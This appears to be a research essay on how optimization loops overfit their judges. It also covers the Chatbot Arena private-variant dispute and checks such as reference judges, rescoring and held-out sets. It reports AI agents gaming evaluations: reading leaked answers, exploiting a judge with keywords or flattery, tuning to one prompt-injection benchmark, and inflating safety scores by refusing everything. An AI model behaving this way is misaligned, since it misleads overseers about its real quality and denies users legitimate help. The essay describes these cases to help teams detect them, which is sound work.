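Over six rounds of changes, rewording the rubric did not help. The best result came from having the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, which Wahi calls the only reliable gain. Matches rose from 23 in the previous round to 28, but the original prompt had already matched 25. A gain of three in the best of six rounds could easily be luck. Soumik's larger comparison of grading methods is better evidence for asking for reasoning first.

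Wahi now keeps some cases out of the loop. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalizes, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. A model judged the held-out cases too, so the result does not rule out that the prompt exploited the judge.

Another safeguard is to include a case that no honest system could pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident, when a badly written test case showed that some agents had access to the answers. Those agents had scored 100 per cent, while the same system without that access scored 68.1. Such a case catches leaked answers well, but not flattery or padding, because a system can exploit a judge's preferences without getting a perfect score.

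### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Human votes have the same two problems. Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models on its users before choosing one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper argues that publishing only the best result inflates a company's score, and that only a few companies knew they could do this.

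To test this, they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. They also ran simulations in which testing many variants raised the best score by 50 points or more.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of abilities in their simulation. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the effect would fade as new votes arrived. It said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test as many variants as capacity allowed.

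Both sides are right about the identical copies, because the difference between their scores was consistent with noise, and noise was enough to move a model four places. The copies' margins of error were around 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level of error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a smaller standard error of about 5, as one would expect with more votes.

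The larger gains in the simulation came from real differences in how much users would like the variants. Arena says that it is good to help companies find their best model and that any substantial gain must come from a better one, which is true if votes measure quality. But if voters consistently prefer flattery or confident mistakes, a company that tests 27 variants will tend to pick one with more of these, and new voters will prefer it too. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update likewise did well with users before its release.

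Singh and colleagues also trained models on Chatbot Arena data. As its share of the training data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the models' win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that a model grades Arena-Hard, so the result does not show how the models would do in human votes. The result still suggests that companies with more of this data can adapt their models to one kind of test.

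Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard, as their paper discloses. The critics asked Arena to publish every private result and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena defended its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

Arena's later changes have dealt mainly with luck. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has labeled models that users tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes. It also now shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the confidence intervals. Each model still has its own rank, so one of the two identical copies would be listed above the other, but their ranges would overlap, which Arena treats as a tie.

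Arena has also corrected for some consistent errors. In May 2026 it adjusted one type of vote because voters favored the answer on the left, and because models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for flattery would be harder, because no label records how much a reply flatters the voter. In July, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced rankings by reward models based on users' past votes. These could make testing faster but would probably reproduce whatever preferences the voters had.

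### Before the loop starts

A team should choose a reference judge before the loop starts, and keep that judge's scores away from the people or agents proposing changes. The reference judge should be good at noticing what the loop's judge misses. For medical advice, it might be a doctor with time to look up each claim. A second model with the same rubric would be a poor choice, since it could give credit for the same irrelevant details.

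Once a research loop uses a judge's scores to select methods, those scores are no longer an independent test of the result. Petri was a fair final test of Anthropic's small models because nobody had selected methods by its results. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This shows that the agent could raise a Petri score, but the team would need another test to measure how much the model's behaviour had improved.

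The team also needs to decide the smallest gain it will believe. It can first measure the noise by scoring the unchanged system about 20 times. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.5, one attempt that changes nothing has a 5 per cent chance of scoring at least 0.8 points above the true average. With 100 such attempts, the highest score has a 5 per cent chance of being at least 1.6 points above the true average.

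A threshold of 1.6 would rule out most real improvements, so the leaderboard works better as a shortlist. If the team scores both the leader and the original system 25 more times, the margin of error on the difference falls to about 0.3 points. A gain of 0.4 would then be believable, as long as the team ignores the score that put the leader on top.

This would have changed what Wahi's loops accepted. The loops kept any approved change that did not lower the score on the training cases, which lets through many changes that do nothing. Some test sets had only 17 cases, so one case could change the score by about 6 points, and repeating an unchanged test could move the result by that much. With so few cases, a team can detect only large improvements.

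The loop should optimise several measures that no single trick can improve at once. Separate benchmarks can share a weakness. For example, a model can improve its results on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT by refusing everything, so a team using them also needs to test whether it answers harmless requests. For medical advice, a team might combine a physicians' rubric with a check that cited pages support the claims and a set of questions with known answers. Adding detail may raise the rubric score, but invented details should lower the other two scores.

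### While the loop runs

Whenever a submission takes the lead, the team should score it again on a fresh sample and put only the new score on the leaderboard. In Arcadia Impact's blog-post run, this would have removed most of the benefit of resubmitting the same text. Averaging the scores of repeated submissions, instead of keeping the best, would have a similar effect. Either is likely to work better than limiting submissions, because the limit had to be strict in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

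In the one run where Wahi measured total token use, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while scoring it took about 45 million. Rescoring a winner once therefore uses about as many tokens as another round of the search. That is still a good use of the budget late in a run, when most apparent improvements are due to luck.

People should also label a random sample of the current system's outputs at regular intervals, since the judge's error rates may change as the system does. If the loop tunes the judge itself, these labels must come from examples not used for tuning. Wahi's judge would have looked much worse after its first test on new repositories.

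Someone also has to read what the loop is selecting. Anyone who opened the winning prompt in Wahi's code loop would have seen that the rubric was missing. Comparing 20 explanations from before and after the other change would have shown the standard opening. In the blog-post run, comparing an early draft with a late one would have been enough to show the problem.

Arcadia Impact found that its agents' descriptions of their work became difficult to understand as the runs went on. Anthropic's agents had to describe each method before they knew its result, and a monitor rejected any method whose code didn't match its description. Another idea is to have a second agent build the method from the description alone and score only that version. A description clear enough for another agent to follow should be easier for a person to check, although agents may share terms that people don't understand.

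The table below gives the likely result of applying each check to these cases.

| Case | Fresh sample, same judge | Different measure | Reading samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted blog post | Finds the problem | Finds it | Finds it |
| Identical models on Chatbot Arena | Finds it | Finds it | May miss it |
| Explanations full of the judge's keywords | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Placeholder instead of a rubric | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
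| Method tuned to one prompt-injection benchmark | Misses it | Finds it | May miss it |

The different measure has to suit the fault. For the placeholder, a team could check whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, because a judge that always gives a 3 does not separate good code from bad. For the keywords, the measure was precision at finding defects. Reading the outputs is less reliable for the prompt-injection method, because they would look fine on the familiar benchmark.

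### When to stop

The team should compare the loop's score with the reference judge's at fixed intervals. If the loop's score has risen by more than the smallest believable gain and the reference score has not, the team should pause the loop. One flat reference result may be noise, so the team can collect more reference scores before deciding whether to resume. A clear fall in the reference score is a reason to stop immediately.

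On Anthropic's deception benchmarks, a team following this rule might have stopped around the middle of the leaderboard and lost nothing, since the winner did no better in the audits. On prompt injection, the team would have given up 0.4 points of the 6.6-point improvement over the untrained model on Petri's scale. The rule would not have helped with the first version of Wahi's keyword prompt, where one change may have produced the whole jump in score and the team would have had to reject that change.

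It also makes sense to stop the loop once its score has levelled off. In a week-long Anthropic run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winning submission appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions both beat it and passed the checks. Running the loop longer makes it more likely that a submission will take the lead by luck.

When the scores diverge, either judge could be wrong. A reference judge that favors short answers may mark down an answer for including a warning the patient needs. The team should have experts compare outputs from before and after the divergence, without telling them which are which. If the experts prefer the later outputs, the team needs a better reference judge. If they prefer the earlier ones, the team should go back to that version and fix the loop's judge before continuing.

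Choosing a version by its reference score is also selection, so the team should set aside some questions and human labels that nobody looks at until the loop ends, and report the result from those. If the team restarts the loop after a disappointing result, it will need a new set.
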